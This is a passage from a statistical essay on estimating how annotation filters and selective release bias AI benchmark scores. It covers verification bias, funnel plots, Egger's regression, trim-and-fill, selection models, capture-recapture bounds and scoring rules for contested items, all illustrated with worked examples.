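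*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a prostate cancer study in which 166 of 403 men had a biopsy. The corrected specificity of MRI scans rose from 50.7% to 78.9%. But 221 men had tested negative on all three of the study's screening tests, and only one of them had a biopsy, because software had flagged something on his scan. The method used his result to represent the other 220. If his biopsy had shown cancer, the method would have counted all 221 men as cases, and the estimated sensitivity of MRI would have dropped from 88% to about 7%. Day and colleagues repeat the usual advice to biopsy a random sample of people who test negative.

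That advice is hard to follow when the test is an invasive procedure. Lenders have a similar problem because they see repayments only from the applicants they accept and would have to risk money to learn about the rest. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) finds that guessing the outcomes of rejected applicants has only modest potential to improve a credit-scoring model, and that correcting the model's evaluation is more promising. Dataset builders have it easier than doctors or lenders, because labelling a discarded item costs no more than labelling a retained one.

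### When the discard pile is missing or hard to score

**If only the counts remain,** the auditor can still report the worst-case range. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of scans for appendicitis that did this. Of 589 patients, 63 were lost before a final diagnosis, so the researchers calculated the scans' accuracy as if all 63 had appendicitis and again as if none did. The auditor can also report what a given full-pool score would require. To reach 85% on the full pool, the model in the example would have to get 125 of the 200 removed items right, or 62.5%.

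If the builders deleted the removed items and kept no counts, the auditor knows neither the share removed, w, nor the score on those items, q. The auditor can still report the retained score, describe the filter, and show the range of full-pool scores for several plausible values of w. For ETHICS, a retained score of 90.6% would give a range of 84% to 91% if the filters removed 7% of the pool, and 45% to 95% if they removed half. If the original sources still exist, the auditor can collect new items and run the same filter on them. The resulting removal rate and scores apply to the old pool only if the sources and annotators have changed little.

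**A different panel labels the sample.** Pavlou and colleagues call the medical version differential verification. In a study of lung scans for blood clots, 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had the definitive test, and the researchers followed the other 74 for a year instead. These scans correctly ruled out a clot in 91% of the 57 patients who had the definitive test and 96% of all 131. The researchers concluded that the true figure was between the two.

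An auditor can improve the estimate by mixing in a random sample of retained items, as in an audit of the sampling frame. Suppose the model matches the new panel on 86% of 200 retained items and 60% of 50 discarded ones. Its full-pool score by the new panel's standard is 0.8 × 86% + 0.2 × 60%, or 80.8%. Both parts are now estimates, so their variances add and the margin of error grows to 4.7 points. Without the retained sample, the auditor should report the two scores separately and name the panel behind each.

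The 84.5% estimate counts the majority's answer as correct. An auditor who thinks no label can be called right for the removed items can instead report three counts for the example: 725 items where the model matched the published key, 75 where it didn't, and 200 removed items with no agreed answer.

Pavlou and colleagues describe a strict rule that counts a medical test's unclear results as errors. In a review of heart scans, a standard measure of accuracy was 0.93 under this rule, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 under other rules. The rule would be suitable for scoring a model's evasive answers to clear questions, but it would unfairly penalize a model for saying that a contested question is contested.

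### An unfiltered reference sample

Builders can prevent most of these problems by setting aside a small random sample of the candidate pool before running any filter, including deduplication. The annotators who label the rest of the data should label this sample under the same instructions, and the builders should keep every item and every vote. They should also run each filter on the sample and record which items it would have removed.

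A sample of 300 items from the example pool would estimate the full-pool score of 84.5% with a margin of about four points. This is less precise than sampling 50 discarded items, because about 240 of the 300 would come from the part of the pool that the builders keep anyway. The recorded filter decisions identify the other 60 or so, which the filter would have removed. Combining the model's score on those items with its score on the whole retained set recovers the lost precision, reducing the margin to 2.5 points. The sample also remains useful if someone later deletes the discarded items or adds another filter.

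The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial included a check of this kind. It enrolled nearly 19,000 men with low levels of PSA, a blood marker for the disease, tested them regularly for seven years, and then offered all of them a biopsy regardless of their test results. According to *Getting It Right*, more than half of the men with cancer in the placebo group had had normal results throughout, so biopsies of only the men with abnormal results would have missed those cancers. Some men presumably declined the biopsy, so the sample was not perfectly random.

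A reference sample can't represent cases that never entered the candidate pool, and it will contain some plain errors, which the builders should mark but not delete. But it takes little annotation work. Three annotators would cast 900 votes on a sample of 300 items, compared with 3,000 on the whole pool, and most of those 900 votes would also count towards the retained set.

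## Funnel plots and asymmetry tests for missing data

Sampling discarded items does not help when a whole dataset is missing. A team that finds low agreement among its annotators may decide not to release the dataset, and outsiders then see neither the retained items nor the discarded ones. Funnel plots, which meta-analysts use to look for unpublished trials, may help detect missing datasets.

### The shape of the funnel

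Each study is a point on a funnel plot. The horizontal axis gives its estimate, such as a drug's effect on deaths, and the vertical axis gives its standard error, reversed so that the most precise studies are at the top. According to Sterne, Sutton and colleagues (2011), in *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses*, large studies should lie close to the true effect and small ones should scatter widely on both sides, forming an upside-down funnel. If all the studies measure the same effect and none are missing, about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. If small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished, one of the funnel's lower corners is empty.

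An empty corner in a funnel plot can have causes other than missing studies. A meta-analysis of small trials found that intravenous magnesium reduced deaths after a heart attack, but a very large trial, ISIS-4, later found no benefit. The funnel plot of these trials is clearly asymmetrical. Yet many of the small trials had reported benefits that were not statistically significant, and publication bias would tend to exclude such results. Sterne and colleagues therefore also suspect flawed methods in the small trials, or changes in routine care such as wider use of aspirin.

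### Egger's regression

Researchers are poor at spotting publication bias in these plots by eye. Egger, Davey Smith and colleagues (1997), in *Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test*, proposed a regression to test for asymmetry. *Evaluating methods for testing publication bias in meta-analyses with confounding covariates* gives a modern version:

Y = β₀ + β₁s + u + e

Here Y is a study's estimate, s is its standard error, u is real variation between studies and e is sampling error. The regression gives more precise studies more weight. The slope, β₁, is zero in a symmetrical funnel, so the test checks whether the fitted slope is further from zero than chance would explain. The constant, β₀, is the predicted result of a study with no sampling error, and some analysts use it as a corrected estimate. The 1997 version divides the equation by s, which swaps the roles of slope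 and constant, so many papers report "Egger's intercept" as the measure of asymmetry.

### Trim-and-fill

The statisticians Sue Duval and Richard Tweedie published trim-and-fill in 2000. It estimates how many studies are missing from one side of the funnel and adds substitutes for them. The example below uses invented kappas from eight datasets.

| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
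|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

1. Average the estimates, weighting each by 1/s². This gives 0.643.
2. Rank all eight by their distance from the average, with the closest ranked 1, and add up the ranks of those above it. The sum, T, is 27. In a symmetrical funnel it would be about 18, half the total of all the ranks.
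3. Estimate the number of missing datasets as (4T − n(n + 1))/(2n − 1). With n = 8, this is (108 − 72)/15 = 2.4, which rounds to 2.
4. Set aside the two highest kappas, average the rest, and rank all eight again around the new average. Repeat until the estimated number stops changing. It settles at 4, with an average of 0.626.
5. Put the four highest kappas back and add a mirror image of each on the other side of 0.626. The added values are about 0.58, 0.53, 0.50 and 0.45.
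6. Average all 12 values. The corrected estimate is 0.626.

If the true kappa is 0.6, the correction has removed less than half of the error. The four added values only mirror observed ones. If small datasets really have higher agreement, trim-and-fill adds the same four values and makes the estimate worse.

### Missed bias and false alarms

*Quantifying the risk of error when interpreting funnel plots* compared Egger's regression with two other tests on simulated meta-analyses. With ten trials, all three tests had low power, so they usually missed real bias. Egger's test needed either extreme bias or many trials, for example more than 50, to detect bias even half the time. Sterne and colleagues advise against using the tests on fewer than ten studies, or on studies with similar standard errors, which rules them out for most meta-analyses.

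Low power also makes a positive result less trustworthy. Suppose 20 of 100 meta-analyses are biased and a test wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. With 50% power, it flags ten biased meta-analyses and four sound ones. With 15% power, it flags only three biased ones but still four sound ones.

Real differences between studies also cause false alarms. In a letter published under the same title as Egger's paper, Stuck, Rubenstein and Wieland (1998) attributed one of that paper's asymmetrical plots to true differences between the trials.

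### Datasets as points

In the annotation version, each point is a dataset and its estimate is an agreement statistic such as kappa. Its precision depends on how many items at least two people labelled, which can be a small part of the dataset. Klie and colleagues found 91 agreement values that came from such subsets, whose median size was 200 items.

For two annotators and two equally common labels, the standard error of kappa is roughly √((1 − κ²)/N), where N is the number of items that both labelled. With a kappa of 0.6, the standard error is about 0.10 for 64 items and 0.02 for 1,600.

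If true kappa is 0.6 everywhere and teams release a dataset only when they measure more than 0.6, half of the datasets are released. The average of the upper half of a normal curve is about 0.8 standard errors above its centre, so the expected reported kappa is 0.6 + 0.8s, where s is the standard error. This has the form of Egger's equation, with a constant of 0.6 and a slope of 0.8. The expected kappa is 0.68 when the standard error is 0.10 and 0.616 when it is 0.02, so small datasets would look more consistent than large ones even though their annotators agree equally well.

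The same cutoff affects other datasets differently:

| True kappa | Standard error 0.10 | Standard error 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% released, average 0.65 | Almost none released |
| 0.6 | 50% released, average 0.68 | 50% released, average 0.616 |
| 0.7 | 84% released, average 0.73 | Almost all released, average 0.70 |

The top row matters most for hard cases. When people often disagree on a topic, a team that measures agreement carefully will almost never pass the cutoff, while a team that checks a few dozen items sometimes will. The published datasets on that topic would then mostly be the ones with the least reliable agreement figures.

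The standard error of kappa depends on kappa itself. With 64 items, it is about 0.05 for a kappa of 0.9 but 0.12 for a kappa of 0.3, so high values look more precise. This tilts the funnel in the opposite direction from selective release and can conceal it. An analyst can avoid most of the problem by using the number of items in place of the standard error. *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism*, a meta-analysis of psychology experiments, did this by running a second version of Egger's test on 1/N.

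Second, true agreement varies a lot between datasets. If half the released datasets had a standard error of 0.10 and half 0.02, and true kappa were 0.6 in all of them, an analyst would need fewer than 20 datasets for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in average kappa between the two halves. If true kappas instead had a standard deviation of 0.1 around 0.6, the analyst would need about 175.

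### Uniform filtering leaves no trace

The funnel stays symmetrical if every dataset builder removes contested items by the same rule. If every builder's filters raised kappa by about 0.39, as those for HelpSteer2-Preference did, all the points would move right by that amount and the funnel would center on the wrong value. A funnel plot can therefore reveal the selective release of whole datasets, but not the uniform removal of items within them. Detecting that removal requires counts of excluded items from the builders.

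But if small projects filter their items more strictly than large ones, the plot becomes asymmetrical even if every team released its data. Analysts should therefore use agreement measured before filtering. A team can also publish a dataset but leave out a low kappa. Only 52% of the publications with human annotators in Klie's survey reported any agreement measure, so a gap in the funnel may come from unreported statistics rather than unpublished datasets.

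### Checking other explanations

Small datasets may have higher agreement because their builders hired experts, chose easier tasks or wrote better instructions. *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?* (Bayerl and Paul, 2011) examined 346 agreement percentages from 96 studies in which people transcribed speech or identified the meanings of words. Agreement averaged 86% after intensive training, 75% after brief training and 70% without any. It fell as the number of categories or annotators rose. Experts and novices both averaged 81% overall, but for word meanings experts averaged 88% and novices 73%. Any of these factors could produce an asymmetrical funnel if it varies with dataset size.

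An analyst can check for this by drawing a separate plot for each kind of project. Suppose that expert projects have a true kappa of 0.75 and about 100 items each, while crowdsourced projects have a true kappa of 0.55 and about 2,000 items each. Plotted together, they make a lopsided funnel, even though each group is symmetrical on its own. With enough datasets, the analyst can instead add expertise, training, subject and number of categories to Egger's equation and see whether the slope shrinks. Missing information limits both approaches, since only about a third of the studies Bayerl and Paul reviewed reported whether the annotators had received training.

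According to Klie and colleagues, Krippendorff's alpha tends to favour smaller samples. To measure this, an analyst can take a large dataset with published votes, draw many random samples of 100 items, and compare their average alpha with the alpha for the whole dataset.

The most direct check is to collect new labels for small datasets with high reported kappas. Similar annotators, given the same instructions and training, would label new items from the same sources. If the datasets passed a cutoff of 0.6 by luck, their average kappa should fall from 0.68 to about 0.60. If their annotators or instructions were better, it should stay near 0.68. Twenty datasets with 64 new items each would probably be enough to distinguish these explanations.

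### Bunching above a cutoff

A bunching test looks for too many values just above a customary cutoff and too few just below it. It doesn't need standard errors, so it can be applied to many papers that can't be included in a funnel plot.

Hussey, Alsalti and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to psychology in *An Aberrant Abundance of Cronbach's Alpha Values at .70*. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer related questions in a questionnaire, and researchers often treat 0.70 as the minimum acceptable value. The team extracted more than 180,000 values from two sets of journal articles and a database of psychological tests, and found more values at 0.70 than justifiable measurement practices could explain. Possible causes include publication bias and "α-hacking", in which researchers adjust a measure until its alpha reaches the threshold on their data.

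The obvious cutoff for kappa is 0.6, above which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes agreement as generally acceptable. Suppose 40 published kappas lie within 0.02 of it. If the distribution is smooth, about 20 should be on each side. Chance alone would put 28 or more above the cutoff less than 1% of the time.

Rounding complicates the test because a paper that reports "0.6" may have measured 0.57 or 0.64. An analyst should recalculate kappa from the votes where possible, and otherwise check for similar peaks at 0.5 and 0.7. Conventional cutoffs also differ. Another common scale starts "substantial" agreement at 0.61, and Krippendorff's guidance uses 0.667 and 0.8 for alpha. Trying every cutoff will probably turn up a peak somewhere, so the analyst should choose one in advance for each statistic.

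Bunching can expose some filtering that a funnel plot misses. If teams delete contested items one at a time until kappa reaches 0.6, kappa values will pile up just above 0.6. But retraining annotators until they reach the same target would also produce a peak, and that agreement may be real. Bayerl and Paul suggest that a community's standards influence when teams stop trying to improve agreement. Records of each annotation round would help distinguish filtering from retraining.

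### Evidence so far

No published study appears to have used a funnel plot, Egger's regression or a bunching test on agreement in AI annotation or benchmark datasets, so this use is a proposal. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) used a funnel plot and Egger's regression, but each point on its plot represented an experiment on how well people perform with AI help.

The closest precedent is *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010), which collected studies of how well reviewers agree about the same manuscript. Reliability fell as studies got larger, from 0.40 with 100 manuscripts to 0.34 with 500, though the paper's regression coefficient implies a steeper fall, to about 0.30. Bornmann and colleagues attribute this to publication bias, arguing that journals accept a small study of reviewer agreement only if the agreement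 is high. Academic discipline, blinding and three other factors did not explain the differences between studies. But small studies might have covered journals whose reviewers share unusually similar standards, and the analysis could not test that.

The evidence on selective release of annotated data is mixed. Bayerl and Paul found average agreement of 86% when teams annotated data for use in automatic annotation, such as training sets, but 74% in studies of reliability itself. They say that values below 80% are generally considered too low for training sets and therefore go unreported. However, part of the gap arose because the reliability studies often used untrained annotators. Bayerl and Paul also recorded how much material each study annotated, but they used this to weight the results, not to test whether smaller studies reported higher agreement.

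Klie's survey is evidence against a strict agreement cutoff for releasing datasets, because most of the Krippendorff's alphas it recorded were below 0.667. A weaker preference for high agreement would be much harder to detect. If teams released every dataset with a kappa above 0.6 and half of those below it, the expected kappa at a standard error of 0.10 would be 0.627, compared with 0.68 if they released only those above 0.6.

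A first study could start from Klie's public records, which give the agreement measure, its value and the size of any subset for papers that reported them. Those records cover text datasets of many kinds up to 2022, so the study would have to add recent preference, safety and moral datasets. It would also need information that papers often omit:

| Data for each dataset | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Every vote, or a table of how often each pair of labels occurred | To recalculate kappa and its standard error |
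| Number of items with at least two labels | To measure precision separately from kappa |
| Agreement before any filter | To separate selective release from item removal |
| Annotators' expertise and training, number of categories, subject and instructions | To check other explanations |
| Any target for agreement, and the result of each annotation round | To interpret bunching |
| Whether the team released the dataset and reported its agreement | To find out what is missing |

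Researchers can't fill in the last row from published papers alone. They would have to ask annotation teams about abandoned projects, or have teams register new ones before labelling begins. The first row is also a serious obstacle. Bayerl and Paul left kappa out of their meta-analysis partly because papers seldom give the label frequencies needed to calculate its standard error. Klie and colleagues found no confidence interval for any agreement value in their survey. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, recommends reporting such intervals, which would let later analysts place a dataset on a funnel plot without access to its votes.

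## Selection models that estimate how much was removed

A lopsided funnel plot suggests that results are missing but gives only a rough idea of how many. A selection model estimates the number by describing how results arise and how likely each is to be kept. An analyst can fit one to a filtered dataset even if its builders did not report how many items they removed, as long as they published the votes on the items they kept.

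### The model and its origins

Let f(x) be the distribution of results before any selection, and let π(x) be the chance that a result x is kept. The kept results then have the distribution

f_kept(x) = π(x) × f(x) / K

where K is the average of π(x) over all the results, or the share that survive. Dividing by K makes the probabilities add up to 1. It also gives the number of missing results, because n kept results imply n/K in total. Suppose 200 studies are split evenly between significant and nonsignificant results, and journals publish all of the first group and 10% of the second. K is 0.55, and the 110 published studies imply a total of 110/0.55, or 200.

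In 1984, the statistician Larry Hedges proposed an extreme selection model in which nobody sees nonsignificant results. *Infinite Diameter Confidence Sets in Hedges' Publication Bias Model* (2019) calls that model unrealistic and traces the more general version, with a weight π(x), to a 1988 paper by Iyengar and Greenhouse. *Modeling Publication Selection Effects in Meta-Analysis* (Hedges, 1992) made the weight a step function of statistical significance, which is constant within each band of results and jumps at the edges. The model estimates the height of each step along with the average and variance of the true effects.

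More steps make the model more flexible but leave fewer studies to estimate each one. *Selection models with monotone weight functions in meta analysis* (2011) notes that most meta-analyses have a small or moderate number of studies. *Modelling publication bias and p-hacking* (2019) therefore prefers few steps. It also requires each weight to be a probability, since a study's chance of being published can't be above 1.

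Economists know the idea from James Heckman's work in the 1970s. A survey records wages only for women who have jobs, and women who would earn little are more likely to stay at home, so the recorded average is too high. Heckman's model has one equation for the wage and another for the decision to work:

wage = a + b × schooling + u

a woman works if c + d × young children + v > 0

Here u and v stand for everything the survey didn't measure. If they are correlated, working women earn more or less on average than the others would have earned with the same schooling. When both follow normal curves, the expected wage of a working woman is a + b × schooling + ρσλ, where ρ is the correlation between u and v, σ is the spread of u, and λ grows as her chance of working falls. Correcting for selection with the ρσλ term is most credible when some factor, such as having young children, affects whether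 a woman works but not what she could earn. A dataset's builders could create such a factor by applying a stricter agreement threshold to a random half of their items.

*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies the correction to machine-learning models' uncertainty and argues that reweighting the data fails when selection depends on something unobserved. An agreement filter selects data in this way.

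### Estimating the weights from published results

*Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) gives two ways to estimate the weights when nobody knows what went unpublished.

One uses replications. Suppose researchers repeat every published study and report the new result whatever it is. Before selection, pairs with result a in the original and b in the repeat are as common as pairs in the opposite order, because both studies measure the same thing in the same way. Any imbalance among the published pairs must come from the selection of the originals:

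(pairs with b first, then a) / (pairs with a first, then b) = π(b)/π(a)

If 100 significant results are not significant when repeated, while only 10 nonsignificant ones become significant, a nonsignificant result is a tenth as likely to be published as a significant one.

The other method needs only the original studies and compares precise ones with imprecise ones. If study size is unrelated to the true effect, the imprecise results should look like the precise ones with extra random noise. When the imprecise studies include fewer nonsignificant results than this predicts, the size of the shortfall is used to estimate the weight of nonsignificant results. The method uses the same information as a funnel plot, so it also fails if small studies really do examine larger effects.

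Both methods yield only ratios. Halving every study's chance of publication would leave the published record looking the same.

Andrews and Kasy applied both methods to 18 laboratory experiments that were published in two leading economics journals and later repeated by another team. Using the replications, they estimated that a nonsignificant result was 0.029 times as likely to be published as a significant one (standard error 0.027). Using the spread of the original results, they estimated 0.038 (standard error 0.051). By either estimate, journals were more than 25 times as likely to publish a significant result. After correction, the 95% confidence intervals of 12 experiments included zero, compared with two before.

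The estimates match closely, which supports the second method, the one that relies on the stronger assumption, but 18 experiments is a small test. The replicators had also chosen the most important significant finding in each paper, so the weight reflects their selection as well as the journals'.

### The same model for an agreement filter

| Publication | Agreement filter |
|---|---|
| A study's result | An item's vote split, such as 4–1 |
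| The true effect | The share of all suitable annotators, p, who would choose answer A |
| The chance of publication | 1 if the split meets the threshold, otherwise 0 |
| A replication | A fresh panel on the same item |
| Studies of different sizes | Panels of different sizes |

The weights are easier to find for agreement-filtered datasets than for published experiments, because dataset builders usually state their threshold. But under a 4-of-5 rule, a 3–2 vote has a weight of zero, so Andrews and Kasy's corrections can't be used, for the same reason that inverse-probability weighting can't. A few nonsignificant experiments get published, and analysts can use them to estimate what the missing ones look like. The agreement filter removes every 3–2 item, so an analyst has to infer those items from the 5–0 and 4–1 ones, which requires an assumption about how p varies from item to item.

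### An example with 900 surviving items

Suppose five annotators chose between two answers for each item, and the builders released the 900 items on which at least four agreed. The votes were unanimous on 600 and split 4–1 on 300. For a single item, let c = p(1 − p), which is 0 when everyone would give the same answer and 0.25 when people are evenly split. If the votes are independent, the chances of each split, whichever answer wins, are

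P(5–0) = 1 − 5c + 5c²

P(4–1) = 5c − 15c²

P(3–2) = 10c²

**A beta distribution.** One natural choice is a symmetric beta distribution for p, with both parameters equal to α. Averaging the chances above over that distribution gives two ratios:

(4–1 items)/(5–0 items) = 5α/(α + 4)

(3–2 items)/(4–1 items) = 2(α + 1)/(α + 3)

The first ratio must equal 300/600, so α = 4/9. This gives a U-shaped curve, with most items near full agreement. The second ratio is then 26/31, so the estimated number of removed items is 300 × 26/31, or about 252.

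**A mixture.** Now suppose the pool contained C clear items, on which each annotator errs with probability e, and S items that divide people evenly. The counts require

600 = C[(1 − e)^5 + e^5] + S/16

300 = 5C[(1 − e)^4 e + (1 − e)e^4] + 5S/16

and the number removed is 10C(1 − e)²e² + 10S/16. With an error rate of 5%, the solution is 737 clear items and 480 evenly split ones. With 1%, it is 574 and 872.

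| Model of the pool | Items in the pool | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, α = 4/9 | 1,152 | 252 | 22% |
| Clear items with 5% errors, plus evenly split items | 1,217 | 317 | 26% |
| Clear items with 1% errors, plus evenly split items | 1,445 | 545 | 38% |

All three models reproduce the 600 and the 300 exactly, but each has two free parameters and only two counts to fit, so the exact match is not evidence for any of them.

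A confidence interval doesn't solve this, because it accounts for chance variation in the votes but not for a wrong model. If the beta model is correct, chance variation in the two counts puts the number removed between about 223 and 283, a range that excludes the figures from both mixtures.

*Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (Schimmack, 2026) shows that a selection model can badly misestimate publication bias when its assumptions fail. In one simulation, half of the nonsignificant results were missing, and the data otherwise met the assumptions of a step-function model. The model estimated the weight for nonsignificant results at 0.54, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.59. In another simulation, half were again missing, but the true effects had a skewed distribution and selection was gradual. The same model estimated the weight at 1.20, with an interval of 1.11 to 1.30, as though journals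 favoured nonsignificant results. Its correction raised the average effect from 0.13 to 0.17, although the true average was zero.

Across a much larger set of simulations, the step-function model's 95% intervals contained the true amount of bias only about half the time, though they did so 94% of the time where the model's assumptions roughly held. Schimmack recommends another method, z-curve, whose intervals contained the true value 97% of the time. Schimmack helped develop z-curve, and the simulations reused a design from an earlier validation of it, but the step-function model's failures don't depend on how well z-curve performed. Z-curve works on significance tests and has no direct equivalent for vote splits.

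### What the counts establish without a model

Ecologists use almost the same equations to estimate how many animals live in an area from how often they trap each one. The animals never caught correspond to the 3–2 items. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) gives an example with five trapping sessions in which two standard distributions predict nearly identical records for the animals caught. For every 100 animals caught, one distribution implies that 83 were never caught, and the other implies 156.

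Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini replied in *On identifiability in capture-recapture models* that the total can be identified within the families of distributions that ecologists commonly use. This is true, and is why the beta model gave a single answer above, but the analyst can't determine from the data which family to use. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012) show in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* that analysts can still estimate a lower bound on the unseen share.

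Vote splits also give an upper bound on the number of items removed. A 4-of-5 rule keeps even an evenly divided item 37.5% of the time, whereas some animals may be almost impossible to trap, so there could be any number of them. An evenly divided item is twice as likely to split 3–2 as 4–1, and the ratio is lower for any less divided item. The number removed is therefore at most twice the number of 4–1 items, or 600 in the example. It reaches that bound if nobody errs on clear items and every other item divides people evenly.

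The lower bound is 66, which applies if every item in the pool has the same p of about 0.91. That could mean that every item is clear and annotators err 9% of the time. The same 900 items could therefore have come from a pool with no contested items or from one in which 960 of 1,500 were evenly split.

Even these bounds assume that all five annotators are equally likely to give the minority answer. If one careless member of each panel made all the errors, 300 items could split 4–1 and none 3–2.

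### A check on real votes

The splits that Leonardelli's team published for its sample of OffensEval tweets can serve as a test. Of every 1,000 tweets, 756 were unanimous, 148 split 4–1 and 96 split 3–2. An analyst who saw only the first two numbers would get these estimates of the third:

| Method | 3–2 tweets per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Beta | 109 |
| Mixture, 3% errors | 72 |
| Mixture, 1% errors | 223 |
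| Bounds | 12 to 296 |
| Actual | 96 |

The beta model is only 13 too high. It also does fairly well on the wider pool of tweets, where it gives 146 per 1,000 and the team's projection is 124. A smooth spread of opinion may be more realistic than a pool in which every item is either clear or evenly split. But both comparisons rely on the same team's annotators judging whether tweets are offensive. They are a good enough reason to start with the beta model, but not to trust it on moral dilemmas, where opinion may cluster differently.

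### What narrows the range

**More annotators per item.** A 4-of-5 rule leaves two kinds of split to compare, while an 8-of-10 rule leaves three. If ten people had judged each of the three pools in the example, the builders would have released these items:

| Model of the pool | 10–0 | 9–1 | 8–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 444 | 209 | 161 |
| Mixture, 5% errors | 442 | 242 | 97 |
| Mixture, 1% errors | 520 | 69 | 79 |

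These are easy to tell apart. But a larger panel with the same percentage rule also lets fewer contested items through, which leaves the analyst with less data for estimating how many were removed. Extra votes help most when the threshold stays lenient.

Suppose a new five-member panel rates each of the 900 retained items and splits 3–2 on 135 of them (15%), so those items fail the second time. By the symmetry that Andrews and Kasy use, failing and then passing is as common in the full pool as passing and then failing, so about 135 of the removed items would pass if a new panel rated them. Every item has at least a 37.5% chance of passing, so at most 135/0.375 = 360 items were removed. Removed items are at least as contested as retained ones, 85% of which passed again, so at least 135/0.85 = 159 were removed.

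The fresh votes cut the range from 66–600 to 159–360 without any assumption about the shape of p. They required 4,500 judgments, as many as the original votes on those items. Collecting fresh votes on a random 300 of the items would require 1,500 judgments and put the 3–2 rate at 15%, plus or minus four points, which widens the range to about 111–456. If the new annotators come from a different population than the original ones, a difference between the panels will be mistaken for contested items.

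A model's score can be used to test the mixture with 1% errors. In that mixture, about 327 of the 900 retained items are evenly split, and their labels are in effect coin flips. Any model will match about half of those labels, so no model should score much above 82%. If one scores 90%, the mixture is wrong, unless the model memorised the labels in training. This check takes no extra work, because benchmarks normally come with scores.

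**The size of the candidate pool.** If the builders report that they started with 1,250 items and used no other filter, subtracting the 900 that remain shows that they removed 350, so no selection model is needed. When several filters ran, as with *UrduMMLU*, the difference also includes items removed for other reasons.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows why it is useful to publish the number of items removed. Two experts labelled each question about responsibility or blame, and the team removed the 1,161 of 8,800 questions (13%) on which they disagreed. All 7,639 remaining questions have a 2–0 vote, so a selection model has no other kind of split to extrapolate from. If each question had two possible labels, the retained votes alone would fit any number of removals from zero to 7,639. The team also reports how filtering changed the mix of labels, which no selection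 model could have recovered.

**A sample of removed items.** If the removed items were saved, new votes on a sample of them can distinguish between explanations that fit the same counts. New panels would agree on most of the removed items if the 66-item case above were true, but would keep splitting over them if the 600-item case were true.

### A sensitivity analysis to report

*Publication Bias in Research Synthesis* (Vevea and Woods, 2005) introduces a method for meta-analyses with too few studies to estimate the weights. The analyst chooses several plausible sets of weights in advance and recalculates the result with each. Schimmack objects that readers can dismiss an unwelcome result by calling the chosen weights too extreme.

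With an agreement filter, the analyst knows the weights but not the make-up of the pool, and so would vary the make-up instead. The table shows the results for the 900 items under the mixture model. Annotators' error rate on clear items varies by row, and the split of opinion on contested items varies by column.

| Error rate on clear items | Contested items split 50–50 | 60–40 | 70–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
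| 1% | 545 removed | 469 | 314 |
| 3% | 433 | 376 | 257 |
| 5% | 317 | 278 | 198 |

Every cell fits the published votes perfectly. If the annotators were careful, more items must have been removed, because mistakes can explain fewer of the 4–1 votes.

Schimmack's objection is weaker if data determine some of the inputs. Suppose the builders had mixed in 200 check questions with known answers, and 30 of the 1,000 votes on them were wrong. The error rate would be 3%, give or take one point, which would narrow the first column's estimates of the number removed to between about 375 and 490. But check questions tend to be easier than ordinary clear items, so the real error rate may be higher and the number removed lower. Fresh votes on the 4–1 items would help in choosing between the columns.

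The analyst can then use the number removed to estimate a model's score on the full pool. On an item with a 3–2 vote, a model that gives the wider population's majority answer matches the panel's majority with probability p, which is 50% in the first column and 70% in the last. Suppose such a model scores 80% on the 900 retained items. With 545 removed items, its score on the full pool would be (720 + 0.5 × 545)/1,445, or 69%. With 198, it would be (720 + 0.7 × 198)/1,098, or 78%. An honest report would give the range of 69% to 78% beside the published 80%, along with the threshold, the counts of each split and the limits of 66 and 600. It would also repeat the analysis with the beta model and state that all of these figures assume independent votes. If the range is too wide to support a conclusion, such as which of two models is better, the builders need to release more information.

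### A proposal that builders could test

No published study appears to have fitted a selection model to an annotation filter, so this use of the method is a proposal. The closest work is the ImageNet-v2 correction by Engstrom and colleagues, who fitted mixtures of beta distributions to new votes. They wanted to compare accuracy on two sets of images and did not estimate how many candidates the filter had removed.

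Datasets with complete votes would allow a proper test, in which one person hides the removed items and another estimates how many there were. *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026) describes a suitable dataset. Nine assessors rated 253 subject lines that language models had written for a mental-health service, and the filter kept the 137 on which at least six assessors agreed, so the correct estimate would be 116. This test would be harder than the example here, because an algorithm tried many thresholds on the same ratings before the team settled on six of nine. The ratings also had several categories, so the model would need a more general distribution than the beta. If the estimates failed on datasets like this one, analysts would have little reason to rely on them when the number of removed items is unknown.

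## Scoring models and judges on contested items

Analysts need selection models only when builders have discarded the contested items. Builders who keep those items have to decide how to score them.

Suppose five annotators judge a dinner guest who praises a bad meal. Three call the praise wrong and two call it not wrong. The table shows the scores for four possible model responses, where 1 is the maximum.

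| Scoring rule | "Wrong" | "Not wrong" | "60% of people would say wrong" | "People disagree about this" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Full distribution of votes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | No score |
| Acceptable answers (at least 30% of the votes) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recognising disagreement | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

**The majority label** is the easiest rule to apply, but one vote can decide the label of a contested item. If 60% of all suitable annotators would say "wrong", the majority of a new panel of five would say "not wrong" 32% of the time.

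**The full distribution** rule scores a model as one minus the gap between the share of people it predicts and the share in the panel. A plain "wrong" counts as a prediction of 100%. This rule uses all the information in the votes, including their noise. A model that correctly predicts 60% will miss the share in a panel of five by 17 points on average, so the best achievable score on such items is about 0.83.

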